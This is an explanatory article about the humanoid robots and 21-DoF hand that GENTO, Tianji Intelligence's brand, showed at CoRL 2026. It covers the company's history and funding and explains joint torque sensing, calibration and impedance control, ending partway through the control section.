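# GENTO's humanoid robots and dexterous hand at CoRL 2026

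## What GENTO showed in Austin and who makes it

GENTO is a Chinese brand of humanoid robots. Its parent, Tianji Intelligence, is a company in Dongguan, Guangdong province, that makes robot arms, the joints inside the arms and the sensors inside the joints. In November 2026, GENTO took two robots and a prototype hand to the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, Texas. The arms on both robots measure how hard each joint is pushing. Tianji has built its recent business on selling that ability to other robot makers, and it now also sells complete robots under the GENTO name.

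CoRL is an annual academic conference on robots that learn their behaviour from data instead of following an engineer's line-by-line instructions. Companies exhibit alongside the talks. The 2026 meeting took place in the week of 9 November. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on the blog of the chip company NVIDIA, put the number of submitted papers in the thousands and described a shift in the field from locomotion (walking, rolling, hopping) to manipulation, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. NVIDIA sells computers and supplies software for that kind of work, so it has an interest in the shift. GENTO's exhibit still fitted the shift well, since nothing the company brought can walk.

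### The booth and its demonstrations

Most of the public information about the exhibit comes from GENTO. Its press release, *Tianji Intelligence Debuts 21-DoF Dexterous Hand at CoRL 2026* (2026), is datelined Austin, 10 November. *At CoRL 2026, GENTO Unveils a 21-DoF Hand* (2026), a longer account, appeared in Gizmodo the next morning under the byline "Partner Content With GENTO". It is an advertisement in the form of an article, so its claims are GENTO's and not findings by Gizmodo's reporters.

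CoRL 2026 was GENTO's first appearance at the conference. At Booth 602, which was open until 1 p.m. on 11 November, it showed GENTO Luna, a wheeled robot with two arms; TIANJI Marvin Pro, a two-armed robot on a fixed base; and the dexterous hand.

Luna mirrored a visitor's movements in real time, which is a form of teleoperation, where a person controls a robot that copies their movements. During the mirroring, the visitor controlled where the arms went. Luna then handed an object back to the visitor, and it is less clear whether a person controlled that motion. GENTO presents the hand-over as part of the teleoperation demonstration, which suggests that a person did, but a stored or learned motion would have looked much the same from the front of the booth. The demonstration can safely be read as showing how closely and smoothly Luna can follow a human, but it is weak evidence of what Luna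 can do alone.

Marvin Pro gave the autonomous demonstration of the two. A visitor described an object aloud, and the robot identified it in a group and fetched it. A system of this kind has to turn speech into words, match the words to something in a camera image, choose a grip and move the arm there. According to GENTO, no person steers the robot through those steps. The demonstration was narrow, because only the object changes each time. GENTO published no count of attempts and failures with its description, so the demonstration shows that the robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

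The hand has 21 degrees of freedom (roughly, 21 separate ways to bend or swivel), and GENTO called it a prototype. Luna also has dexterous hands made by GENTO, but GENTO does not say they are the new prototype, so the hand-over to visitors should not count as a test of the prototype.

Another demonstration appeared away from the booth, in NVIDIA's launch video for GR00T 2, a model that predicts future video and robot actions together. In the video, GR00T 2 controls a Marvin Pro that Tianji had fitted with a custom head and body.

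### Force, torque and a screw

Driving a screw by hand involves nearly everything GENTO's engineers care about. A person turns the screw by applying torque, which is turning force about an axis. Torque equals the force multiplied by its distance from the axis, and is measured in newton-metres (N·m). If the fingers push sideways around the rim of a screwdriver handle 3 centimetres thick, with 100 newtons in all, they act 0.015 metres from its centre. The torque on the screw is then 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 N·m.

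The person's shoulder also supplies torque, because they have to push on the screwdriver to keep it in the slot. Suppose they push with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the line of that push passes half a metre from the shoulder, the shoulder has to supply 20 × 0.5 = 10 N·m to maintain it. Tianji's products depend on doing this calculation in reverse. If sensors measure the torque in each joint of a robot arm, a computer can subtract the part that holds up the arm's own weight and use the remainder to calculate how hard the tool is pressing, without a sensor in the tool.

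The screwdriver must also be in the right place and at the right angle. A degree of freedom (DoF) is one independent way a mechanism can move. It usually corresponds to one joint axis, but it doesn't need its own motor. A tool in open space has six DoF, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring a screwdriver to any screw from any direction. GENTO's arms have seven, and the extra joint lets the elbow swing aside, for instance to avoid an obstacle, while the hand stays in place.

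Many factory robots control only position. The program specifies a path, and the motors push as hard as necessary to keep the tool on it. This causes problems when driving a screw. A standard 4-millimetre machine screw sinks 0.7 millimetres with each turn, so a driver that stays at the same height soon loses the slot, and one that descends too fast grinds into the metal. Force control lets an engineer also specify how hard the robot pushes, or how it yields when pushed. The engineer can set a downward force of 20 newtons, and the tool follows the screw down without anyone calculating its depth in advance.

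The robot still has to find the screw, detect that it has gone in crooked, and back it out. In the research shown at CoRL, a policy handles this. A policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. Developers often train policies on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly performs the task through the robot. Many laboratories gather their data this way, and Luna's mirroring game is a small public version of the process.

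GENTO makes two arguments for force sensing in its Gizmodo article. The first is that a robot without it can carry out a planned motion but cannot adapt when a part resists, a surface shifts or an object lies slightly out of position. This is largely right about resistance but overstated about position, because a camera can show that an object has moved and a policy can correct the arm's path without a force reading. The second is that a robot that never measures force cannot record what happened during contact, so those recordings are missing from any later training. This is necessarily true, but only experiments can show whether policies trained with the extra recordings perform better.

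### Humanoids without legs

GENTO uses "humanoid" for machines that don't walk, since Luna rolls and Marvin Pro is bolted in place. The rest of the industry uses the word about as loosely. The British company Humanoid, whose fundraising 智东西 covered in *欧洲诞生一家人形机器人独角兽，A轮融资10亿* (2026), offers a two-legged robot and also a "wheeled humanoid", a factory machine that is 2.2 metres tall and weighs 300 kilograms. Genesis AI's wheeled prototype, Eno, has a smooth body and two highly dexterous hands but no head. The company describes the design as "human in function, not in form", according to Humanoid.guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands*.

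These machines each have two arms arranged roughly like a person's, for work on objects that people normally handle. Wheels are a reasonable choice for this work. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it leans on a screwdriver. A heavy wheeled base removes most of that problem, but it is poorly suited to stairs and rough ground. Marvin Pro is less humanoid than Luna. It is closer to a workbench with arms than to a body, and GENTO itself describes it as a fixed-base dual-arm platform.

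### Three names for one business

The company's full name is Guangdong Tianji Intelligent System Co., Ltd., but in English it usually goes by Tianji Intelligence. It uses the brand TIANJI for its robot arms and GENTO for complete robots. Its Marvin range consists of force-controlled arms and two-armed robots, which is why the Marvin Pro in GENTO's booth bore the TIANJI name. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 listed two GENTO robots in *首发|蚂蚁集团、SOFINA，领投了一家广东具身智能公司* (2026): Luna, which folds down to pass through narrow doors and which Tianji intends for homes, service work and research, and Skye, a wheeled robot with a lifting body for collecting training data. Skye was not one of the two robots displayed in Austin.

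GENTO has described its status in two ways, a day apart. In the press release, it called itself "Tianji Intelligence's embodied robotics brand" ("embodied" is the industry's term for AI that acts through a physical body). In the paid article, it called itself "an independent humanoid robot brand incubated by Tianji Intelligence". The press release is the better guide, because the funding rounds reported in the press all went to Tianji, and 智东西 treated Gento (its spelling) as a line of Tianji products.

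GENTO may have a commercial reason to stress its independence anyway. Tianji sells robot arms to dozens of humanoid robot makers, and with GENTO it has begun to compete with them. These customers may be more comfortable buying parts from Tianji if the competing robots carry another name. GENTO has not given this as its reason.

The brand is new. In May 2026, Tianji was still talking about incubating humanoid products and brands, according to EqualOcean's *Hillhouse, Meituan, and Tencent co-led the investment*. By early September, Tianji had told 智东西 that Gento robots had drawn large orders and that volume deliveries had begun.

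### From Everwin's automation division to humanoid arms

According to EqualOcean, Tianji began as the internal automation division of Shenzhen Everwin Precision Technology and took its present name in 2021. Everwin is a publicly traded maker of precision parts, and its Chinese name sometimes appears in English as Changying.

Sources disagree about when Guangdong Tianji Intelligent System was founded, probably because there were two companies. A report from the news site Jiemian, carried by 证券时报 alongside its own *天机智能完成B++轮战略融资*, gives 19 May 2015. Dou (2026), in *Chinese Robotics Startup Tianji Bags USD147.4 Million From GL Ventures, Meituan*, gives 2017. *Guangdong Tianji Robot*, a profile on the website of the industrial-network standard EtherCAT, describes a firm of that name which Everwin and Yaskawa, a Japanese maker of motors and industrial robots, set up as a joint venture in July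 2017 with a registered capital of 50 million yuan. Caproasia's *Guangdong Tianji Robot* (2026) treats the two companies as one business and swaps the two years in its headline, but its description of the robot company also gives 2017.

The joint venture made conventional factory machines. Caproasia lists six-axis arms, robots for food handling, and SCARA robots, which are fast arms that swing in a horizontal plane and suit small assembly jobs. By the end of 2022, Tianji had more than 800 clients and more than 10,000 robots in operation, many of them in electronics, car electronics and household appliances.

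GENTO says Tianji began developing its own torque sensors in 2015 using MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems), which are tiny mechanical parts made with chip-manufacturing methods. If that date is right, the sensors are as old as the company and predate the joint venture with Yaskawa, but the date comes only from GENTO. The shift towards humanoids is easier to trace from outside sources. In March 2025 the listed company 星云股份 (Xingyun) announced a partnership with Tianji to bring humanoid robots into the making and servicing of lithium batteries and electric vehicles. Later that year, according to GENTO, Tianji delivered thousands of force-controlled humanoid arms.

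Everwin's control of Tianji has weakened. Xingyun's announcement called Tianji an Everwin subsidiary, but by May 2026, according to the Jiemian report, Everwin held 27 percent and a Hong Kong entity called CLH 142 held 19.7 percent. EqualOcean still described Tianji that month as wholly owned by Everwin, which cannot be right, since the same article reports that outside investors had just bought in. At the end of October, the financial site 中财网 described Everwin's stake with the Chinese term for a minority holding in *长盈精密具身智能放量 机器人订单加速落地* (2026). The two companies also remain linked by family. Caproasia reports that Tianji's legal representative, the person Chinese law empowers to act for a company, is Chen Xi, the daughter of Everwin's founder Chen Qixing.

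Everwin is also a large supplier to the humanoid industry. It told investors that it delivered about 690,000 humanoid robot parts in 2025 and about 860,000 in the first half of 2026, as 每日经济新闻 reported in *长盈精密：2026年上半年人形机器人零组件交付86万件，超2025年全年* (2026). Its customers include Tesla and the American robot maker Figure, according to analysts' notes summarised by 中财网. Robots are still a small part of its business. In the first nine months of 2026, its embodied-AI and AI-hardware business brought in 419 million yuan of the group's 16.45 billion yuan in revenue, and the group made a net loss of 66 million yuan.

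### The money raised in 2026

On 25 May 2026 Tianji announced that it had raised 1 billion yuan, about $147 million, in two linked rounds, Series B and B+. GL Ventures, the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, and Meituan, the Chinese delivery and local-services company, led the rounds. The internet company Tencent and the venture firms Gaorong, Luminous and GGV also took part. Dou and Jiemian both reported a valuation of nearly 10 billion yuan, while EqualOcean reported 8 billion, or about $1.2 billion. The higher figure has more support, but both value Tianji at more than $1 billion.

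A strategic round, Series B++, followed on 8 September. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, and the Belgian investment company Sofina led it, and Gaorong and Tencent invested again. 证券时报 and 智东西 reported the round without an amount. Tianji named much the same uses for the money each time: research, mass production and sales abroad. In May, a little under six months before its booth in Austin, it had specifically said it wanted its own sales and support teams in North America.

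## How the joints measure torque

A motor small enough to fit in a robot's elbow spins fast but produces little torque, so most robot joints also contain a gear reducer, which trades speed for torque. In a torque-sensing joint, the sensor usually sits between the reducer and the next piece of the arm, so any torque that passes between the joint and the arm goes through it. The sensor is a piece of metal, often a ring, that twists slightly under load, and electronics measure the twist.

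The ring twists very little, because a soft ring would make the arm wobble. TE Connectivity's *Cobot 扭矩传感器* (2024), a product page from a large maker of connectors and sensors, describes a ring with a stiffness of more than 100,000 N·m per radian. It is made for collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work near people. A torque of 20 N·m therefore turns one side of the ring against the other by at most 0.0002 radians, which moves the end of a 0.6-metre arm by about a tenth of a millimetre. GENTO says Tianji's joints detect 0.02 N·m, a torque a thousand times smaller. In TE's ring, that torque would move the end of the arm by about a tenth of a micrometre.

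### From a twist to a number

Many torque sensors are shaped like a spoked wheel, with the gears attached to the hub and the arm attached to the rim. Torque bends the spokes, which stretches one side of each spoke and compresses the other. Strain, written ε, is the change in length divided by the original length, and engineers measure it in millionths, or microstrain. At 100 microstrain, a millimetre of steel stretches by 0.1 micrometres.

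A strain gauge turns this into an electrical change. It is a thin resistor fixed to the metal, and when the metal stretches, the gauge stretches too and its resistance R rises:

ΔR/R = GF · ε

GF is the gauge factor, which depends on the gauge's material and is about 2 for metal foil. At that value, 100 microstrain raises the resistance of a common 350-ohm gauge by 0.02 percent, or 0.07 ohms. Warming in the connecting wires can change the resistance by as much.

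Engineers therefore compare gauges with one another, in a circuit called a Wheatstone bridge. If two equal resistors sit in series across a supply voltage, the point between them is at half that voltage. A bridge has two such pairs side by side, and its output is the difference between the two midpoints. In a full bridge, all four resistors are gauges. One gauge in each pair stretches while the other shrinks, and the second pair has them in the opposite order. One midpoint then rises to ½V(1 + ΔR/R), the other falls to ½V(1 − ΔR/R), and the difference is

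V_out / V_supply = ΔR/R = GF · ε

With foil gauges at 100 microstrain, the bridge produces 0.2 millivolts for each volt of supply, or 1 millivolt from a 5-volt supply. The smallest torques a robot has to register produce far less. In *Design and testing of harmonic reducer integrated with torque sensor* (2024), a bridge built into a robot's gear reducer produced 0.249 millivolts per N·m. At that sensitivity, 0.02 N·m produces about 5 microvolts. An amplifier enlarges the signal, and a converter turns it into a number.

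That number is still a voltage. Converting it to a torque requires calibration, which means applying known torques and recording the sensor's output. Kim, Ham and Kim (2026), in *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming Calibration*, describe a new joint sensor developed at the Korean university KAIST. It uses light instead of strain gauges, with eight infrared detectors that pick up the movement of a reflective surface as four spokes bend, but the calibration problem is much the same. They hung test weights on a lever attached to the sensor, five times in each direction and up to about 25 N·m, with a commercial reference sensor in line. An ordinary least-squares fit left enough noise to hide any torque below 0.048 N·m. A second fit, which also penalised noise in the stretches of data with little or no load, lowered that limit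 to 0.022 N·m with the same hardware.

### Silicon gauges and heat

A metal gauge changes resistance mainly because it becomes longer and thinner. In silicon, strain also changes how easily electric charge moves through the crystal, and this effect is much larger. A silicon gauge can have a gauge factor of about 100. At the same 100 microstrain, a full bridge of silicon gauges produces 10 millivolts per volt, fifty times the output of foil. Designers can use the extra signal to measure smaller torques, or make the ring stiffer and accept less strain.

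Silicon's drawback is its sensitivity to heat. Depending on how the manufacturer treats the silicon, a gauge's resistance can change by 0.1 percent or more per degree Celsius, so 10 degrees of warming can change it as much as the 100 microstrain did. A full bridge cancels most of this, because four gauges that warm equally leave both midpoint voltages unchanged. But the gauges never match perfectly, and a robot joint heats unevenly because the motor is on one side. The gauge factor also falls as the silicon warms, and the bridge cannot cancel that because it shrinks the whole signal.

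The usual remedy is to put a thermometer next to the gauges and correct the readings in software. Kim and colleagues did this for their optical sensor, which also drifts with temperature. They held it at seven temperatures from −10 to 50°C for 20 minutes each and fitted a curve to the drift. In a one-hour test at room temperature with a steady 10 N·m load, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.033 to 0.022 N·m.

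Heat also seems to account for much of the error in TE's ring. TE lists nonlinearity and hysteresis (a difference between readings as torque rises and as it falls) at no more than 0.25 percent of full scale each, but temperature drift at 0.5 percent for the zero point and 0.7 percent for sensitivity. The drift figures probably cover the whole compensated range, from 0 to 85°C. The product page gives them per degree, which cannot be right, because a change of a few degrees would then exceed the 1.5 percent that TE states for all errors combined.

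The glue that attaches strain gauges also causes drift as it ages. TE Connectivity says its process avoids the organic epoxy responsible, so the zero point stays stable for longer. According to Kim and colleagues, workers commonly attach the gauges by hand, which is expensive and hard to scale up. MEMS manufacturing helps with cost, since a chip factory can make thousands of identical silicon gauges on one wafer. MinebeaMitsumi, a Japanese components maker, combines a MEMS chip with an elastic body in a force sensor that weighs 3 grams.

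Tianji calls its sensor MEMS, but its announcements do not describe the design. The most likely design is a metal ring with silicon strain gauges, although MEMS parts can also measure movement through a change in capacitance. In its May funding announcement, as EqualOcean reported it, Tianji called itself the first company in the world to develop its own MEMS joint torque sensors and put them into robot joints. The claim is only plausible if it refers to companies that make both the joints and the sensors, because other suppliers sell MEMS torque sensors for robot joints, and TE Connectivity was promoting one in a report written before 2020. Silicon gauges have been used in robotics for even longer. *6-axis force torque sensor*, a page from an old product catalogue, describes wrist sensors with six bridges of semiconductor gauges.

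### The arms from DLR

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) did much to develop torque-sensing joints. Engineers have reported ways to measure torque inside a robot's gears since the 1980s, according to a DLR study summarised in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics Researchers Provide New Data on Robotics*. DLR later built a series of lightweight arms with a torque sensor in every joint.

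DLR's *Mechatronic design of the LWR III* describes the third of these arms, which has seven joints, like GENTO's. Each joint has a full bridge of strain gauges between the gear unit and the carbon-fibre structure. The measuring range shrinks along the arm, from ±165 N·m at the first two joints to ±70 N·m at the next three and ±30 N·m at the last two. DLR used the readings to damp vibration, to make the arm softer or stiffer on command, and to detect collisions anywhere along it. This arm therefore already had most of the force-control capabilities GENTO describes today.

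The German manufacturer KUKA turned DLR's design into a commercial product. Franka, another German company, used the same approach in a cheaper arm, the Panda, which became common in research laboratories. *Franka Emika Panda*, a technical profile of the arm, traces its torque sensing and collision detection to work at DLR. The current model still has a sensor on the output side of each of its seven joints, according to Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026). Since the basic arrangement is decades old, Tianji's contribution probably lies in cost, weight and volume, and perhaps in accuracy.

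### Other ways to obtain the torque

The cheapest method needs no sensor in the joint. An electric motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, which the motor's driver already measures. Multiplying the motor's torque by the gear ratio gives the torque at the joint, minus friction losses in the gears. That friction can easily hide small torques. DLR's arm has a gear ratio of 160 in most joints, so 0.02 N·m at the output corresponds to 0.000125 N·m at the motor. When the joint is still, friction alone can also hold a light load, so a person can lean on the arm without changing the motor current.

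Kim and colleagues measured the effect on a geared motor rated at 18 N·m, in which static friction took up about 0.13 N·m. When they requested 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 N·m using current alone, the motor delivered about 30, 40 and 65 percent of the request. With their torque sensor in the control loop, the typical error fell to about 0.0026 N·m in all three cases. The sensor still reduced the error at higher loads. When the requested torque swung back and forth by 10 N·m, the typical error was 1.2 N·m with current alone and 0.15 N·m with the sensor. The comparison slightly favors the sensor, because the sensor version also had a feedback controller and the current-only version had no friction model. Designers of sensorless arms do use friction models, which correct part of the error. But friction changes with temperature, wear and load, so the models have to account for those changes.

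Another option is to reduce the friction. A joint with a low gear ratio of, say, 8 loses less torque in the gears, so its motor current gives a better estimate of the output torque, although some friction remains. The joint is also easy to push backwards by hand, and many walking robots use joints like this. However, to hold 40 N·m, the motor has to supply 5 N·m through a ratio of 8, compared with 0.25 N·m through a ratio of 160. It therefore has to be larger, and it gets hot when the arm holds something still, which a robot at a workbench does for much of the day.

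A series elastic joint extends the ring sensor's principle by placing a spring between the gears and the arm, soft enough for ordinary angle sensors to measure its twist. If the spring has a stiffness of 300 N·m per radian and the angle sensor divides a full turn into 16,384 steps, each step corresponds to about 0.12 N·m. A softer spring gives finer torque steps and absorbs more shock, but the arm responds more slowly and is harder to hold in place. The spring also has to survive millions of bends. Zhejiang University's 2016 patent *Elastic torque sensor* describes choosing the material, shape and heat treatment for flat torsion springs as difficult and treats fatigue fracture as a safety problem.

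The last common option is a six-axis sensor at the wrist, which measures all three forces and all three torques on the tool. Because the sensor is close to the tool, gear friction and most of the arm's weight don't affect the reading. It can also measure forces that joint sensors barely detect. If the arm is almost straight and something pushes on the hand along the line of the arm, the force passes close to the joint axes and produces almost no torque in them, but a wrist sensor measures that force in full. However, a wrist sensor doesn't measure contact behind it, so the reading may not change if a person bumps into the robot's elbow. Kim and colleagues point out that it also cannot measure friction in the individual joints.

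FUTEK's *Torque Sensors for Robot Joint Control* puts the weight of a joint sensor at about 30 grams and that of a six-axis sensor at about 400 grams. FUTEK was arguing for joint sensors, and its six-axis figure is high. MinebeaMitsumi's six-axis sensor weighs 3 grams, though it is rated for only 40 newtons. Many humanoid makers now buy both kinds. An executive at the Chinese sensor maker 蓝点触控 (Link-touch), quoted by 第一财经 (2026) in *当力传感器从高配变标配*, said that force sensors in wrists, ankles and joints had gone from a premium feature to standard equipment. Link-touch sells all of these sensors, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

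### Resolution is not accuracy

Resolution is the smallest change that a sensor can distinguish from its own noise, and accuracy is how far a reading can be from the true value. A kitchen scale that displays single grams but always reads 50 grams too high has good resolution and poor accuracy. Drift is a slow change in the reading while the true value stays the same, and it worsens accuracy over time without affecting resolution. Bandwidth is how quickly the torque can vary before the sensor can no longer track it. TE's ring has a bandwidth of at least 1,000 hertz. The 160 hertz that GENTO quotes is for a joint's whole torque loop, which also includes the motor.

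MinebeaMitsumi lists two resolutions for its small force sensor, a theoretical one of 0.001 newtons and an effective one, limited by noise, of 0.04 to 0.06 newtons. A company could make its sensor look better by publishing only the theoretical figure.

The difference between resolution and accuracy is larger still, as the table shows for several devices. The torque values for Franka's Panda are its published force resolution of 0.05 N and accuracy of 0.8 N, each multiplied by a lever length of 0.6 m. TE's values are its percentages applied to a ring with a range of 100 N·m.

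| Device | Resolution (N·m) | Accuracy or error (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| Tianji joint, from GENTO's Gizmodo article | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| KAIST optical sensor, from Kim and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.07 |
| ATI Mini85 reference sensor, from Kim and colleagues | 0.009 | 0.8 |
| 100 N·m ring, from TE Connectivity | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Franka Panda at 0.6 m, from *Franka Emika Panda* | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The 0.07 N·m that makes the KAIST sensor look far more accurate than the rest is its largest disagreement with the reference sensors during calibration. The main reference, the Mini85, is accurate only to 0.8 N·m, or 1 percent of its 80 N·m range. The KAIST figure also leaves out loads in other directions, such as the bending an arm puts on its joints whenever it reaches outwards. When Kim and colleagues bent their sensor sideways with up to about 25 N·m, the torque reading shifted by as much as 0.12 N·m, although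 no torque was acting about the joint's axis.

### The 0.02, 0.3 and 1–5 N·m figures

In its Gizmodo article, GENTO reports detecting torque down to 0.02 N·m, against an "industry norm" of 1 to 5 N·m, and an absolute force-control accuracy within 0.3 N·m. Dividing each figure by 0.6 metres, roughly the distance from a robot's shoulder to its hand when the arm is not fully stretched, gives the force at the hand. The detection limit becomes 0.03 newtons, a little more than the weight of a US cent, while the norm becomes 1.7 to 8.3 newtons, the weight of about 170 to 850 grams. The accuracy becomes 0.5 newtons, about the weight of a small egg.

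GENTO's 0.02 N·m resolution is believable but not unusual. It matches that of the KAIST sensor, and the Mini85's is finer. Franka's older Panda may have had a similar resolution. Duke University's *Robot hand* lists the Panda's torque sensors as having 13-bit resolution, which is 8,192 steps. If those steps span the ±87 N·m that Franka now lists as the torque limit for the first four joints, each step is 0.021 N·m. Noise may make the Panda's usable resolution worse, but GENTO does not say how it treats noise in its own figure.

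The norm of 1 to 5 N·m is much too high for the resolution of arms with joint torque sensors. TE sells sensor rings with ranges from 20 to 500 N·m, and at 0.025 percent of full scale even the largest resolves 0.125 N·m. The norm does fit the accuracy of such sensors, which for these rings is 1.5 percent of full scale, or 0.3 to 7.5 N·m. It also seems to fit arms without joint sensors, since Kim and colleagues found an error of 1.2 N·m using motor current. They quote a force resolution of 3.5 newtons for the UR5e, a popular collaborative arm, which is 2.1 N·m at 0.6 metres. They present this as an example of estimating force from current, but the UR5e has a force sensor in its tool flange, and the figure appears to come from that sensor.

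GENTO does not say where its norm comes from, and there may be no agreed benchmark. Yicai Global's *Mass Production Nears for Six-Axis Force Sensors Vital to Humanoid Robots* reported that humanoid force sensors have no unified industry standards. GENTO seems to be comparing its own resolution with other companies' accuracy, which makes Tianji 50 to 250 times better than the norm. If accuracy is compared with accuracy, 0.3 against 1 to 5, Tianji is about 3 to 17 times better.

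That would still be good, and the 0.3 N·m deserves more attention than the 0.02. Tianji's main arm weighs 8 kilograms and carries 5, according to EqualOcean. Holding that load 0.6 metres out puts 29 N·m on the shoulder, and the arm's own weight adds about 24 if it is centred halfway along. The shoulder sensor must therefore measure more than 50 N·m, so an error of 0.3 is at most 0.6 percent of its range, well below TE's 1.5 percent. Some published figures are smaller. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, gives a force-control accuracy of about 0.2 N·m for a joint with a maximum torque of 33, which is also 0.6 percent. Tsinghua University's *7轴自适应机械臂*, an equipment listing, gives a force-sensing accuracy of 0.1 newtons for a seven-jointed arm, or 0.06 N·m at 0.6 metres. That is so much finer than the other figures that it may be a resolution.

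Whether the 0.3 N·m figure reflects the joint's true accuracy depends on how Tianji measured it. EqualOcean describes it as the "absolute accuracy of joint force control", which suggests that Tianji compared the commanded torque with the torque the joint produced. If the joint's own sensor measured the torque produced, the test would miss any error in that sensor. A sensor that read 1 N·m too high would make the controller apply 1 N·m too little, and the commanded and measured torques would still match. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a separate load cell at the end of the lever. Tianji could do the same and publish results for a cold joint and a hot one, with and without a sideways load.

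Neither figure translates directly into force at a tool, because the computer first has to subtract the effect of the arm's own weight. If its estimate of those 24 N·m is wrong by 1 percent, the error is 0.24 N·m, twelve times the detection limit. The force error also depends on the distance from the joint. An error of 0.3 N·m in a wrist joint 0.1 metres from the fingertips corresponds to 3 newtons at the fingertips. GENTO gives one accuracy for the whole arm, although wrist sensors usually have a smaller range and error.

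How the torque sensors in Tianji's arms will age is also unknown. Tianji delivered its first large batch of force-controlled humanoid arms only in 2025, so few have been in use long enough to tell. Franka Robotics' *Brochure Franka Research 3* (2025) advertises that owners can recalibrate the arm's torque sensors in the field to keep accuracy consistent over its lifetime, which would be unnecessary if the factory calibration lasted.

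## How a torque reading becomes controlled contact

When a torque sensor detects that a tool is pressing too hard, its reading goes to a computer, which commands the motor to correct the force through the gears. The correction has to take effect while the tool is still touching the part.

### Inside the joint module

GENTO's Gizmodo article describes Tianji's joint module as a single unit containing the motor, reducer, driver, encoder and brake. The driver feeds current to the motor's coils, and the encoder measures the joint's angle. Many joints have two encoders, one on the motor shaft and one after the reducer, because the gears between them bend a little under load. The brake locks the joint when the power goes off so the arm doesn't drop.

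GENTO does not name the type of reducer. TE Connectivity describes harmonic reducers as standard in the joints of collaborative robots, so Tianji probably uses one. In a harmonic reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on its outside, and presses those teeth into a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the cup turns backwards by two teeth for every turn of the plug, which gives a ratio of 100. The teeth stay pressed together, so there is almost no backlash (free play before motion at one end reaches the other). Backlash of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder would let a hand 0.6 metres away move by a millimetre. But the thin cup flexes and the teeth rub, and both effects make the joint harder to control.

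GENTO says the module is roughly 25 percent lighter than comparable designs but does not identify them. A fair comparison would need modules with the same torque, speed and parts, since leaving out a brake or an encoder also saves weight. If the claim holds, the saving matters most at the shoulder, which carries the modules in the elbow and wrist. If the modules make up 6 of the 8 kilograms of Tianji's main arm, for example, ordinary modules would weigh 8 kilograms and bring the arm to 10. With its weight centred 0.3 metres from the shoulder, the arm would then put 29 N·m on the joint instead of 24. An extra kilogram in the hand, 0.6 metres from the shoulder, would add the same load.

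Toyota's *T-HR3 TECHNICAL OVERVIEW* describes a 2017 humanoid that already combined these parts, in modules that joined a motor and reduction gear to a torque sensor made from a thin film of chromium-nitrogen alloy. Tianji may gain more from developing its parts, control software and robots together, an approach 智东西 describes. A controller works best when its designers know the friction and flexibility of the joint it drives, and they can learn both more easily if their colleagues build the joint.

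### Four loops

A control loop measures something, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Robot makers usually nest several loops, so that the output of one becomes the target of the next. In a conventional factory arm, if a joint is one degree short of its target, the position loop sets a target speed. If the joint is turning more slowly than that, the velocity loop raises the target current. The current loop then adjusts the voltage on the motor's coils until the current matches its target. Each inner loop has to be several times faster than the loop around it, because the outer loop is designed as if its last target has already been met.

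GENTO says Tianji's arms use "four-loop closed-loop compliant impedance control" but does not name the loops. They are probably current, torque, velocity and position, since a joint torque sensor adds one loop to the usual three. The torque loop usually sits directly around the current loop. It compares the sensor's reading with the requested torque and raises the current if the reading is too low, which corrects for friction in the gears. The position and velocity errors determine how much torque to request.

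A manufacturer can also arrange four loops in another order by adding an outer force loop to an ordinary position-controlled arm. The force loop moves the position target whenever something pushes on the arm. Both designs yield to a push, but they behave differently against a hard surface. GENTO's use of the word "impedance" suggests that Tianji puts the torque loop on the inside.

### From joint torques to a force at the hand

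Torque control in the joints is useful only if the computer knows what torque to request. For that, it needs a model of the arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ − JᵀF

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the arm's mass. The second covers the forces that moving links exert on one another, such as the outward pull on the forearm when the shoulder swings. The third, g(q), is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity. On the right, τ is the torque that passes from the gears into the arm, and F is the force the hand exerts on the world. The joint's torque sensor measures τ directly, so the equation can leave out most of the gear friction.

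When the arm is still, its joint speeds and accelerations are zero, so the torque equation reduces to τ = g(q) + JᵀF. At each joint, g(q) is the torque that supports the arm's weight and JᵀF is the torque due to the contact force.

J is the Jacobian, a table of numbers that converts joint speeds into the speed of the hand, ẋ = Jq̇. The same table also works for forces, because the power going into the joints has to equal the power coming out at the hand if nothing is lost on the way. Power is torque times angular speed at the joints and force times speed at the hand, so τᵀq̇ = Fᵀẋ = FᵀJq̇. This has to hold for any joint speeds, and therefore

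τ = JᵀF

for the part of the torque that comes from contact.

A simple example is a two-joint arm with a horizontal upper arm 0.3 metres long and a forearm of the same length hanging straight down from the elbow. If the hand pushes down with 20 newtons, the line of force passes through the elbow and 0.3 metres from the shoulder, so the shoulder supplies 6 N·m and the elbow none. If the hand pushes outwards with the same force, the line passes 0.3 metres below both joints, and each supplies 6 N·m. The Jacobian is used to convert the hand's force into torques for all the joints at once, and the computer has to recalculate it as the arm moves because these distances change.

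An arm with seven joints can keep its hand in the same place in many different postures, so the controller must also position the elbow. *A C++ Implementation of a Cartesian Impedance Controller for Robotic Manipulators* (Mayr and Salt-Ducaju, 2022) describes a controller for any arm that accepts torque commands. It adds a second set of torques that pull the joints towards a preferred posture, after removing any part of them that would move the hand.

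### A spring made of software

Neville Hogan, an engineer at MIT, set out the most widely used way of choosing F in *Impedance Control* (1985). Hogan argued that a robot in contact with an object cannot dictate both its position and its force in the same direction, because the object has a say in one of them. If a robot pushes a table with exactly 20 newtons, the table determines how far it moves. What the robot can choose is the relation between the two. In the simplest version, the hand behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target:

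F = K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ)

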